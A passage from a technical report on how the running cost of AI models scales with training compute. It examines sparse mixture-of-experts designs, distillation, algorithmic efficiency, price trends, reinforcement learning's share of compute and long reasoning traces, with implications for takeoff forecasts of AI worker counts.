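Sparsity would lower the cost exponent if the best share of inactive parameters kept rising with training compute. The experiments that count only FLOP give little sign of this. In Abnar's and Tian's experiments, the sparsest models performed best at the smallest budgets as well as the largest, so a developer following these results would use the highest practical sparsity at every budget. Abnar and colleagues also found that loss fell with sparsity at about the same rate at every budget.

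When Sarkar and colleagues included communication and memory overhead, the best sparsity was no longer at the edge of the tested range. They varied the training time from 10 to 40 days on 256 chips, and the number of chips from 128 to 1,024 with training time fixed at 30 days. The best share of inactive parameters stayed between about 91.5 and 96.3 percent, with no trend as the compute budget grew. These predictions come from a formula fitted to much smaller runs, so the lack of a trend is more credible than the exact range.

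In *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) trained over 670 sparse models with compute budgets from 1e18 to 3e20 FLOP. At all six budgets, the loss was almost flat for ratios of total to active parameters between 18 and 25, which means 94 to 96 percent of the parameters were inactive. The best ratio hardly depended on compute, but they fixed the number of experts at 288, which limited the ratio to about 32.

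If the best sparsity stays fixed, the exponent depends on how the best active size grows at that sparsity. Three of these studies give an estimate.

| Study | Experts used per token | Exponent, sparse | Exponent, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | 4 of 64, plus 1 shared | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Wan and colleagues | 8 of 288, plus 1 shared | 0.54 | not estimated |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 1 of 32 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

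The exponents for Ludziejewski and colleagues come from the best active sizes they list. With 32 experts, the best active size rises from 0.67 billion parameters at 1e20 FLOP to 12.2 billion at 1e22, while the best dense size rises from 1.7 billion to 18.8 billion.

None of the sparse exponents is below 0.5. Under these exponents, a 10,000-fold rise in training compute raises the compute per token between about 110-fold and 330-fold, compared with 100-fold under the square-root rule.

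The studies disagree about whether sparse models keep their advantage in compute per token as training compute grows. According to the fits of Tian and colleagues, the best dense model uses 1.5 times as much compute per token as the best sparse one at a training budget of 1e20 FLOP, and 1.8 times as much at 1e22. In the results of Ludziejewski and colleagues, the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.5 over the same range, and would reach 1 at about 5e23 if the trend continued. Tian and colleagues tested a design closer to that of current models, with several small experts per token and a shared one, so their result is probably the better guide. However, their training budgets stopped at 3e20 FLOP, and the largest model that Ludziejewski and colleagues trained had only 2.7 billion active parameters.

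Running cost grows more slowly while developers are still moving to sparser designs. Suppose a developer trains the best dense model at 1e20 FLOP and the best model with 32 experts at 1e22. By Ludziejewski and colleagues' figures, the number of active parameters rises from 1.7 billion to 12.2 billion, an exponent of 0.43. This slower growth comes from the change of design, so once sparsity stops rising, the exponent returns to its value for a fixed design. Tian and colleagues also found diminishing returns to extra sparsity, which makes a long decline in the exponent less likely.

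### Released models and the square-root rule

The following table compares seven models with the rule, using the sizes and token counts their developers published. C is 6ND, with N counting only active parameters, and the predicted active size is sqrt(C/120), the compute-optimal size at 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3, Chinchilla and Llama 3.1 are dense. Kimi K2 is from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Trinity Large, from the American company Arcee, and GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, both came out in 2026.

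| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | C | Predicted active size | Predicted ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2e23 | 51 billion | 0.3 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9e23 | 70 billion | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8e25 | 562 billion | 1.4 |
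| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3e24 | 165 billion | 4.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0e24 | 157 billion | 4.9 |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 400 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3e24 | 105 billion | 8.1 |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 744 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8e24 | 239 billion | 6.0 |

Newer models are larger still, but headlines usually give their total parameter counts. SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (July 2026) called Kimi K3 the world's largest open-weights model. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on another model about as large as Kimi K2. Kimi K2 has two and a half times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but uses about one-thirteenth of the compute per token, so total size is a poor guide to running cost.

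All four sparse models use only 3 to 6 percent of their parameters on each token, and their active parameter counts are 4.5 to 8 times smaller than the rule predicts. If DeepSeek-V3 had trained for four months, the same cluster running at the same efficiency could then support about 444,000 workers at 10 tokens per second each, compared with about 99,000 for a model of the predicted size.

It is tempting to credit sparsity with the whole difference, but the last column can't show that. Since C is 6ND,

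predicted size = sqrt(6ND/120) = N·sqrt(D/(20N)) = N·sqrt(τ/20)

where τ is again the number of training tokens per active parameter. Predicted size divided by actual size is therefore sqrt(τ/20), whatever the design of the model. DeepSeek-V3 has 400 training tokens per active parameter, and the square root of 400/20 is 4.5. The total number of parameters does not appear in the formula. Meta's dense Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has a ratio of 9.7, higher than any sparse model in the table.

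Separating the effects of sparsity and overtraining requires an estimate of the best active size for a sparse model. Extrapolated to DeepSeek-V3's budget, the fits of Tian and colleagues imply that the best sparse model would use 2.2 times less compute per token than the best dense one. If the rule's 165 billion is right for a dense model, the best sparse model would have about 76 billion active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has half that number, so sparsity and overtraining would each account for a factor of about two. This split is rough because the extrapolation reaches about 10,000 times the largest budget in the fits, and because DeepSeek-V3 uses a smaller share of its experts than the models that were fitted.

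The table is even less informative about the exponent. A power law fitted to the seven active sizes has an exponent of 0.20, with a standard error of 0.31. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 1.0, which includes the square-root rule, no growth, and growth in proportion to compute. Leaving out GPT-3 raises the exponent to 0.55. Leaving out Llama 3.1 405B instead lowers it to −0.44, which would mean models need less compute to run as training compute grows.

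More models of the same kind would narrow the interval but would not remove the main problem. The seven models date from 2020 to 2026, when developers adopted the Chinchilla ratio, then overtraining, then sparsity. Each change altered the active size for reasons unrelated to the budget. The model with the largest budget in the table is also dense, and its budget is less than a tenth of the estimate for Grok 4. A useful test would need several models from one developer, with the same design and expected use, at budgets that differ by a factor of 100 or more.

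## Distillation and the falling cost of a fixed capability

A developer that already has a large model can use it to train a smaller one, which costs less to run. This is distillation. The large model is the teacher and the small one is the student. In ordinary training, the target for each prediction is the single token that came next in the text. In distillation, the target is the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the loss at each position is

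−Σ p_T(v)·log p_S(v)

where the sum runs over all tokens v, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose the next word in a text is "Paris", and the teacher also gave some probability to "Lyon" but almost none to "banana". Ordinary training treats "Lyon" and "banana" as equally wrong. A student in distillation also learns that "Lyon" is the more plausible mistake. This extra information is one explanation of why distillation works, though researchers have not settled on any.

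In a simpler version, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it in the ordinary way. Training on text doesn't require access to the teacher's internal numbers, although some other methods do, as Erdil (2024) points out in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

*Distillation Scaling Laws*, a paper from Apple, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. One set of experiments used six teachers, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, to teach students of many sizes at four fixed compute budgets. Another kept the students the same and varied the teachers' size and amount of training text. The fitted formula predicts a student's loss to within about 1 percent. In this formula, the teacher's size and amount of training text affect the student only through the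 teacher's own loss, so a small teacher trained for long enough to match a large one's loss can replace it.

With a modest amount of text or compute, distilled students did better than models of the same size trained in the ordinary way. With enough of either, ordinary training always caught up, though this took more compute for larger students. These comparisons leave out the compute used for the teacher. When the researchers included the compute needed to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training always gave the lower loss. Distillation therefore saves compute only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, as it does for a developer that also sells access to its largest model.

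A distilled student can't outperform a model of the same size given unlimited ordinary training, so distillation can reduce running cost only as far as overtraining can. For both, the limit is a model about 7 to 10 times smaller than the compute-optimal model of the same capability, though distillation takes less compute to approach it.

As teachers improved, their students improved at first and then got worse. A stronger teacher's probabilities were better targets but harder for the student to reproduce, and eventually the difficulty outweighed the benefit. The researchers call this the capacity gap and found that it depends on how well the teacher and the student can learn, which is only partly a matter of size. A very large teacher also takes more compute to run. When the researchers counted the compute for both training and running the teacher, the best teacher was only slightly larger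 than the student, and extra compute was better used to train the teacher for longer.

Students in these experiments learned from their teachers' probabilities on web text, but training on a teacher's written reasoning can also work well. In January 2025, DeepSeek released six small models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1. On AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent, the 32-billion-parameter student 72.6 percent and the 14-billion-parameter student 69.7 percent. The same 32-billion-parameter base model scored 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning without a teacher.

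Running cost fell by less than model size did. R1, like the DeepSeek-V3 model it is based on, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, so the 32-billion-parameter student needs only slightly less compute per token, and the 14-billion-parameter student about 2.6 times less. The students also started from pretrained models. The 32-billion-parameter base model, from the Qwen family, had trained on 18 trillion tokens, which took about as much compute as pretraining R1's base model.

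Leading developers seldom publish the sizes of their closed models or say how they trained them, so the extent of distillation is partly guesswork. *Distillation Scaling Laws* lists Google's Gemma and Gemini among the model families where distillation produced better models than ordinary pretraining. Erdil thought OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) treats training small models on a leading model's reasoning traces as one of the main ways a given capability becomes cheaper.

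### Whose training compute counts

The compute behind a distilled model has three parts:

6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

The subscripts S and T stand for student and teacher. The three terms are the student's training, the forward passes in which the teacher produces its probabilities, and the teacher's own training. The square-root rule gives very different answers depending on how many of these terms a forecaster includes in C.

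Suppose a teacher with 913 billion parameters took 1e26 FLOP to train, and its student has a tenth as many parameters. The table shows the running cost that the rule predicts for the student, divided by the student's actual running cost.

| Compute counted as C | Student trained on 20 tokens per parameter | Student trained on 200 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 1.0 | 3.2 |
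| The above plus the teacher's forward passes | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| The above plus the teacher's training | 10 | 12 |

If we count only the student's training compute and assume 20 tokens per parameter, the square-root rule fits exactly because the fixed ratio guarantees it. This fit does not measure how much compute the developer needed to get a model that good.

A takeoff model should include the teacher's training compute, because training compute in the model represents what it takes to reach a capability, and the student would not exist without the teacher. Training compute also determines the size of the cluster. If training the teacher took four months, the cluster could run the student as 5.5 million workers, each generating 10 tokens per second. A forecaster who counted only the student's 1e24 FLOP would get the compute per token right but underestimate the cluster by a factor of 100,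 and so predict only 55,000 workers.

The 5.5 million figure assumes that the student can do the work. If only the teacher can, the cluster supports 550,000 workers, as the rule predicts. The teacher comes first, so a forecast of the number of AI workers on the day a capability first appears should use the teacher's running cost, while a forecast for a year later should allow for students.

### Three readings of better algorithms

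Distillation is one of many improvements that make a given capability cheaper. If better algorithms together reduce the compute needed to train a given capability 100-fold, its running cost could stay the same, fall 10-fold or fall 100-fold.

| Reading | Training compute | Parameters | Training tokens | Capability | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 1e26 | 913 billion | 18 trillion | Original | 1.8e12 |
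| Same-size | 1e26 | 913 billion | 18 trillion | Higher | 1.8e12 |
| Square-root | 1e24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | Original | 1.8e11 |
| In-step | 1e24 | 9.1 billion | 18 trillion | Original | 1.8e10 |

The same-size and square-root readings are compatible. Both apply the rule to physical compute, but they differ in what the developer does with the improvement. A developer that keeps its training budget gets a more capable model at the same cost per token, while one that only wants the old capability can train a model a tenth of the size on a tenth of the text.

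The in-step reading makes a different assumption about the algorithms themselves. Let g be the gain in training efficiency, g_N the reduction in the parameters needed for a given capability and g_D the reduction in the training tokens needed. Since C = 6ND,

g = g_N × g_D

and running cost falls by g_N. The square-root reading assumes that g_N and g_D are both 10. The in-step reading, which is how the Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* treat software progress, needs the whole gain to come from parameters, unless separate improvements make the model cheaper to run without changing its training. If the whole gain came from data instead, running cost at a fixed capability would not fall at all.

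The best ratio of tokens to parameters gives some evidence about which kind of gain has been more common. If each parameter becomes g_N times as effective, the size penalty in the Chinchilla formula changes from A/N^α to A/(g_N·N)^α. The compute-optimal model for the same D tokens then has N/g_N parameters, so the best ratio rises g_N-fold. If each token also becomes g_D times as effective, the ratio changes by a factor of g_N/g_D. Under the in-step reading, a 100-fold gain would raise it from 20 to 2,000. Hoffmann and colleagues found a best ratio of about 20 in 2022, and Meta estimated about 41 for Llama 3 in 2024. The teams used different text and compute budgets, so the comparison is loose, but it fits improvements that saved parameters and data about equally.

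### Prices at a fixed score

Prices are easy to observe, but they reflect chip costs and profit margins as well as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reached a given benchmark score, and found that it fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, at $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53 percent at 12 cents per million. Epoch AI did not model the causes of the fall, and it excluded reasoning models because they generate so many more tokens that comparing prices per token would be misleading.

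*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the cost of running the whole test, multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token. Its data run from April 2024 to November 2025, and its main estimates include only models that had a higher score or a lower price than earlier ones. The table gives the yearly reduction in the cost of reaching a fixed score.

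| Models | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Open-weight, after removing hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

Anyone can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition should keep margins on these models thin. The difference between the first two rows is therefore a rough sign of shrinking margins on closed models. Gundlach and colleagues attribute what remains in the last row to algorithms, broadly defined to include better data, distillation and sparse designs.

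The threefold figure is uncertain. The 90 percent confidence interval for GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold, and the estimate depends on which models are included. Across all open-weight models, including poor-value ones, the cost at a fixed GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the hardware gain alone. The researchers suggest that many developers were optimising for something other than this benchmark, such as speed. The cost of the highest GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest.

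A task can become cheaper even as the price per token rises, if newer models use fewer tokens. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models that scored about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To reach that score, o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million in December 2025. The cost fell about threefold, so the price per token must have risen almost threefold. The square-root rule concerns compute per token, and a forecast that lowered its estimate of that compute because of the threefold saving would get the direction wrong.

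Prices by market segment come closer to testing the same-size reading, because the models in each segment improve over time. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, or fall 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. Removing the hardware gain that Gundlach and colleagues use leaves yearly falls of only 1.3-fold and 1.1-fold. In both segments, most of the benefit of better algorithms seems to have gone into making models more capable, while compute per token fell slowly.

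### Smaller models at the same score

Model sizes are a more direct measure, since neither chip costs nor margins affect them. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the size that a model from a reference family, trained on 1 trillion tokens, would need to match its benchmark scores. Density is this count divided by the model's actual parameter count. Across 29 open models and five benchmarks, the highest density doubled every 3.3 months. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* gives a later estimate of 3.5 months, covering February 2023 to April 2025. At either rate, the model needed for a given score shrinks by a factor of 11 to 12 each year.

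Better algorithms explain only part of this, because density also rises when developers train on more text. The corrected Chinchilla constants imply that a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as one with 23 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. The smaller model's density would be about 2.9 even with no improvement in algorithms.

Xiao and colleagues also compared some models with smaller versions made by distillation or by deleting parameters. The smaller versions usually had lower density, meaning their effective size had shrunk proportionally more than their actual size. The comparison is a useful check on claims for distillation, but it covers a limited number of released models and can't show what the best methods achieve.

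One pair of models shows how several causes combine. According to Scientific American, the smallest model that scored above 60 percent on MMLU had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. These were Google's PaLM, trained on 780 billion tokens, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, trained on 3.3 trillion. Training compute fell 34-fold, from 2.5e24 to 7.5e22 FLOP, while compute per token fell 142-fold, an even larger fall than the in-step reading predicts.

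The rule explains a small part of it. At 20 tokens per parameter, PaLM's budget would have trained a model with 145 billion parameters and Phi-3-mini's one with 25 billion, a 5.8-fold difference. The rest comes from how far each model was from the compute-optimal size:

142 ≈ 5.8 × 3.7 × 6.6

PaLM was 3.7 times too large for its compute budget, and Phi-3-mini was 6.6 times smaller than compute-optimal. Developers can correct an oversized design only once, and overtraining has diminishing returns, so neither factor is a good basis for a long forecast. Phi-3-mini was also trained partly on text generated by other models. The 34-fold figure leaves out the compute of those models, so it overstates the gain in training efficiency.

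### The size of frontier models

The largest language models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, and then the leading models shrank. Erdil used serving speeds and prices to estimate that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o, which also ran two to three times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo, the model in between. Erdil thought his estimate for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two. The estimate is also of total parameters, so compute per token may not have fallen by the same proportion.

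A model that is both smaller and better than its predecessor doesn't fit the same-size reading, but Erdil attributes such models only partly to better algorithms. He also cites the jump in demand for AI after ChatGPT, which made overtraining and distillation worthwhile, and developers' move from the scaling advice of Kaplan and colleagues to Chinchilla's. He expected models to stop shrinking and gave about an 80 percent chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4.

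Data since then are thin. BizTechReports (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Omdia that frontier models have grown by only about 5 percent a year since 2021. If active parameters also grew 5 percent a year while training compute grew fivefold a year, the cost exponent would be about 0.03. That is far too low to project forward. The largest models in 2021 were much too big for their training data, and the later figures must include guesses about closed models.

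### Comparing training efficiency with running cost

A better test of the readings is to compare how fast training and running costs have fallen for the same capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools a 3.2-fold yearly fall in running cost, from Gundlach and colleagues, with three estimates of progress in training efficiency. The pooled rate is about 2.5-fold a year, so the training estimates must be lower on average than the running-cost estimate. Under the square-root reading, a 3.2-fold fall in running cost would need training efficiency to rise about tenfold a year, so the data look closer to the in-step reading.

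This doesn't establish that algorithms mainly save parameters. Running costs also fall when developers overtrain, switch to sparse designs or distil from large teachers, and the confidence interval for the 3.2-fold figure includes the square-root reading's prediction. The stable ratio of tokens to parameters and the comparison of PaLM with Phi-3-mini suggest that better pretraining fits the square-root reading and other changes made running costs fall faster. If so, the fall should slow once developers have used up the savings from those changes.

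Tadepalli models a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI research accelerates by itself with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. He finds that this requires both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the output per unit of runtime compute on those tasks to grow fast enough. If only the share grows, the same compute has to cover more tasks and the AI workforce does not expand. If only efficiency grows, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research.

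The efficiency condition is that

r_E = g_ν / g_R > 1

where g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency and g_R that of research effort. In continuous yearly rates, his central values are 0.92 and 0.86, so r_E is 1.07, barely above the threshold. In his simulations, an explosion occurs in 49 percent of draws. The share is zero among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 percent among the fifth with the fastest. He treats these as shares of draws from uncertain inputs, not as probabilities.

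Pooling training-side and running-cost estimates assumes the in-step reading, and Tadepalli acknowledges that training efficiency is not the quantity his model needs. If 0.92 measured only training progress, and only its square root reached running cost, g_ν would be 0.46 and r_E would be 0.53, well short of an explosion. Using the running-cost estimate alone gives an r_E of 1.36. The square-root figure is probably too low, because his model also counts better performance on a task as higher efficiency, but the choice of reading can still move r_E across the threshold for an explosion.

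### Benchmarks and broader ability

All these trends hold a benchmark score fixed, but an AI worker needs more than that. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year, but warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Developers can also train on test questions by accident, or choose their training data with a test in mind. Below some size, a model may be unable to act as a capable general agent however it was trained.

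Factual knowledge is an exception to the trend towards smaller models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) measured factual recall in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If the densing law applied to facts, accuracy at a fixed number of parameters would have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. The measured trend was about a tenth of that and indistinguishable from zero. The gains in density came from reasoning and other skills.

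A task that requires a lot of knowledge may still need a large model, even as smaller models become able to pass reasoning tests. The effect on compute per token could be modest, because a sparse model can store facts in parameters it seldom uses. A small distilled model lacks those extra parameters and would have to look facts up, which adds tokens to the task.

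## Reinforcement learning and long reasoning traces

The compute needed for a task is the compute per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Since late 2024, developers have changed both by training models to write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. They do this with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

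Reinforcement learning adds training compute without making the model bigger, so the square-root rule overestimates the compute needed per token, which makes the count of AI workers too low. Long reasoning traces multiply the number of tokens per task. The rule leaves this out, which makes the count too high.

### Training compute that does not enlarge the model

Each token in an RL attempt takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter to generate and another 6 to train on, for a total of 8N FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters. Erdil estimated that DeepSeek-R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens during RL. With 37 billion active parameters, that comes to 5.9e23 FLOP, in line with his total of about 6e23.

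Adding RL to the usual formula gives

C = 6ND + C_RL

Let s be RL's share of the total, C_RL/C. Pretraining then gets (1−s)C, and with τ training tokens per parameter,

N = sqrt((1−s)·C/(6τ))

FLOP per token = sqrt(1−s) × 2·sqrt(C/(6τ))

If RL takes a share s of training compute, the compute needed per token is the rule's prediction multiplied by sqrt(1−s). The square root makes this a mild correction. Each token takes 5 percent less compute than the rule predicts if RL's share is a tenth, and 29 percent less if it is half. RL's share would have to reach 90 percent to cut the compute per token to about a third of the prediction.

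The formula assumes the developer keeps τ the same, but RL is also a reason to choose a smaller model. Every attempt uses compute in proportion to N, just as running the model after release does. If RL takes half of training compute, and the number of RL tokens needed doesn't depend on the model's size, Sardana and colleagues' condition for overtraining would make the model a further 2.6 times smaller. The assumption about RL tokens is doubtful, since a larger model may need fewer attempts to learn the same thing.

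### RL's share so far

Public figures are sparse and measure different things. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* collected the estimates available in May 2025. R1's RL took about 20 percent as much compute as pretraining its base model, so s was about 17 percent. RL took under 1 percent as much compute as pretraining for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and under 0.01 percent for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Those two low figures are poor guides to leading models because both developers first trained on reasoning written by other models (R1 for Nvidia, OpenAI's o3-mini for Microsoft), and the figures exclude the RL used to train those other models.

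*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10 percent of the pretraining cost. This is a lower bound, so it doesn't show that the share fell after R1.

Chip time can be a misleading substitute for FLOP. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the chip-hours for each stage of Olmo 3, an open family of models. The later training specific to the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, nearly all of it RL, took about 8 percent of the chip-hours. But chips do much less arithmetic per hour in RL because they spend most of the time generating text one token at a time. Epoch AI assumes they reach 5 to 20 percent of their peak speed in RL, compared with 15 to 35 percent in pretraining. Olmo's case was more extreme because the chips that updated the model sat idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for new attempts.

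Olmo learned from 18.7 billion tokens in RL, which took roughly 4.8e21 FLOP at 8 FLOP per parameter per token. Training the base model took 1.12 million chip-hours, or about 1.2e24 FLOP if the chips ran at 30 percent of peak. RL's share of training compute is therefore around 0.4 percent, or somewhat higher if the model generated many attempts that it never learned from.

The highest figure is for Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor continued the pretraining of an existing open model, Kimi K2.5, and then trained it with large-scale RL. According to Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* (2026), 85 percent of the compute behind the next version, Composer 2.5, went into Cursor's own later training. This figure is secondhand and may include continued pretraining, so it is better read as an upper limit on s. Cursor also didn't choose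 the size of the base model.

| Model | RL's share of training compute (s) | Cost per token relative to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | under 0.01% | 1.00 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | about 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | under 1% | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9% or more | 0.95 or less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 17% | 0.91 |
| Composer 2.5 | up to 85% | 0.39 or more |

The count becomes harder when a developer trains several models to make one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate RL runs for more than ten specialist models, in fields such as mathematics and coding, which then taught a single student. The compute for all of that RL belongs in C_RL, for the same reason that a teacher's training compute belongs in C, even though the developer runs only the student afterward.

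### Whether the share is still growing

RL compute grew very fast at first. OpenAI used 10 times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, which came four months earlier, and Epoch AI thinks this figure almost certainly refers to RL compute. At that pace, RL would have caught up with the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as overall training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year at the time. If RL did catch up with pretraining in 2026, s would now be around one half. The table can't confirm this because it has no figures for leading closed models.

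Studies differ on how best to divide compute between pretraining and RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tests this directly by taking checkpoints from different points in pretraining, spending the rest of a fixed compute budget on RL, and comparing the results. At small budgets, spending most of the compute on pretraining worked best, because RL could do little with a weak model. The best share for RL rose as the budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model of training, in which RL's best share rises with the budget and then falls, and pretraining always gets the most compute. If this holds for real models, RL's share, s, stays below one half and the correction to the rule never exceeds 29 percent.

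The experiments are better evidence than the mathematical model about which way the share s is currently moving. In either case, the exponent changes only while s is changing, as with overtraining and sparsity. If training compute grows 100-fold while s rises from 10 to 50 percent, the cost per token rises 7.5-fold instead of 10-fold, an average exponent of 0.44.

Like RL, Davidson's horizon factor h multiplies training compute without changing the model's size, so an RL share s of training compute corresponds to h = 1/(1−s). His values of 1.5 and 3 correspond to RL shares of a third and two thirds, while R1's share corresponds to an h of 1.2. Both RL and the horizon factor also allow for feedback that comes late. Morrison and colleagues report that in Olmo 3's RL, an average attempt ran to over 10,000 tokens, and the grader could judge it only when it had finished.

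The same correction applies if a forecaster counts failed runs and experiments as training compute. These took 82 percent of the chip-hours for Olmo 3, and Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate by Denain and Wu that final training runs account for 10 to 23 percent of research compute at three major AI companies. If final runs take 18 percent, a forecaster who applied the square-root rule to the whole research budget would overestimate the running cost by a factor of 2.4. This error is larger than any that a plausible RL share would cause for a leading model, and it is easier to avoid.

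### What a longer trace does to an AI worker

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's lead over its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, to the new kind of training rather than to much more training compute. On some science and mathematics tests, a model without reasoning would have needed about 10 times as much training compute to do as well. Applying the square-root rule to this gain in effective compute would wrongly assign the extra running cost to a bigger model, when it comes from the additional tokens used in reasoning.

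Suppose a model needs 1e11 FLOP per token. A 500-token answer takes 5e13 FLOP. If the model first writes a long reasoning trace, bringing the total to 50,000 tokens, the task takes 5e15 FLOP, not counting the extra compute needed to attend to a long text. A developer can produce this 100-fold increase by changing a setting, while under the square-root rule an increase that large would correspond to 10,000 times more training compute.

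The table shows what this does to a cluster that delivers 1e18 FLOP/s.

| | 500 tokens per task | 50,000 tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Workers at 10 tokens per second each | 1 million | 1 million |
| Time each of them takes per task | 50 seconds | 83 minutes |
| Workers that each finish a task every 50 seconds | 1 million | 10,000 |
| Tasks the cluster finishes per second | 20,000 | 200 |

Suppose a cluster runs a million AI workers, and reasoning traces then raise the number of tokens needed for each task 100-fold. If a worker is defined by a fixed rate of tokens, as in Davidson's spreadsheets, there are still a million workers, but each works 100 times more slowly. A worker generating 10 tokens per second, 99 percent of them reasoning, produces one word of finished text every 13 seconds. If a worker is defined by a fixed amount of output, as in *GATE* and the Full Takeoff Model, the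 number of workers falls to 10,000. The cluster does a hundredth as much work under both definitions, but a forecast that counts workers by token rate can fail to show any of this loss.

The definitions also differ in how soon they imply a task can be finished. To finish a 50,000-token task in 50 seconds, a single copy must generate 1,000 tokens per second. If it can't, extra compute lets more tasks run in parallel but doesn't finish any one of them sooner. For work in which each step depends on the last, such as a chain of experiments, the slower worker may be the more realistic picture.

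If the number of tokens per task grows as C^b, the compute needed per task grows as C^(a+b). The number of workers that the training cluster can support at a fixed output then grows as C^(1−a−b), as long as training runs stay the same length. With a at 0.5, this number stops growing once b reaches 0.5, or ten times as many tokens per task for every 100-fold rise in training compute. For a+b to match the exponent of about 1.4 that *GATE*'s defaults imply, b would have to be 0.9.

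### Parallel attempts and teams of agents

A developer can also run the model several times on the same problem and keep the best answer. With k attempts of T tokens each, the task takes k × T tokens. Sixteen attempts at 50,000 tokens make 800,000 tokens, or 8e16 FLOP in the example above, which is 1,600 times the compute of the short answer.

If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1−p)^k. Reaching a 90 percent chance takes 45 attempts when p is 5 percent, but only 11 when p is 20 percent. A moderately better model can therefore be several times cheaper on hard problems even if its tokens cost more.

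Repeated attempts also require someone or something to recognise the right answer. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson of how far repeated attempts can usefully increase runtime compute. They give a range of up to six orders of magnitude when answers are easy to check, as with a program that has to pass a test, and about one and a half when answers are hard to check. Most office work is probably closer to the hard-to-check case, which limits how much parallel attempts can raise the cost of an AI worker.

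RL can make some of these attempts unnecessary. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, RL greatly raised the share of problems that models solved on the first try. For the larger models, however, the share solved at least once in 16 tries barely changed and sometimes fell. Much of what RL taught these models was therefore to reliably give answers they could already find occasionally. For such problems, training compute spent once replaces up to 16 attempts on every later use.

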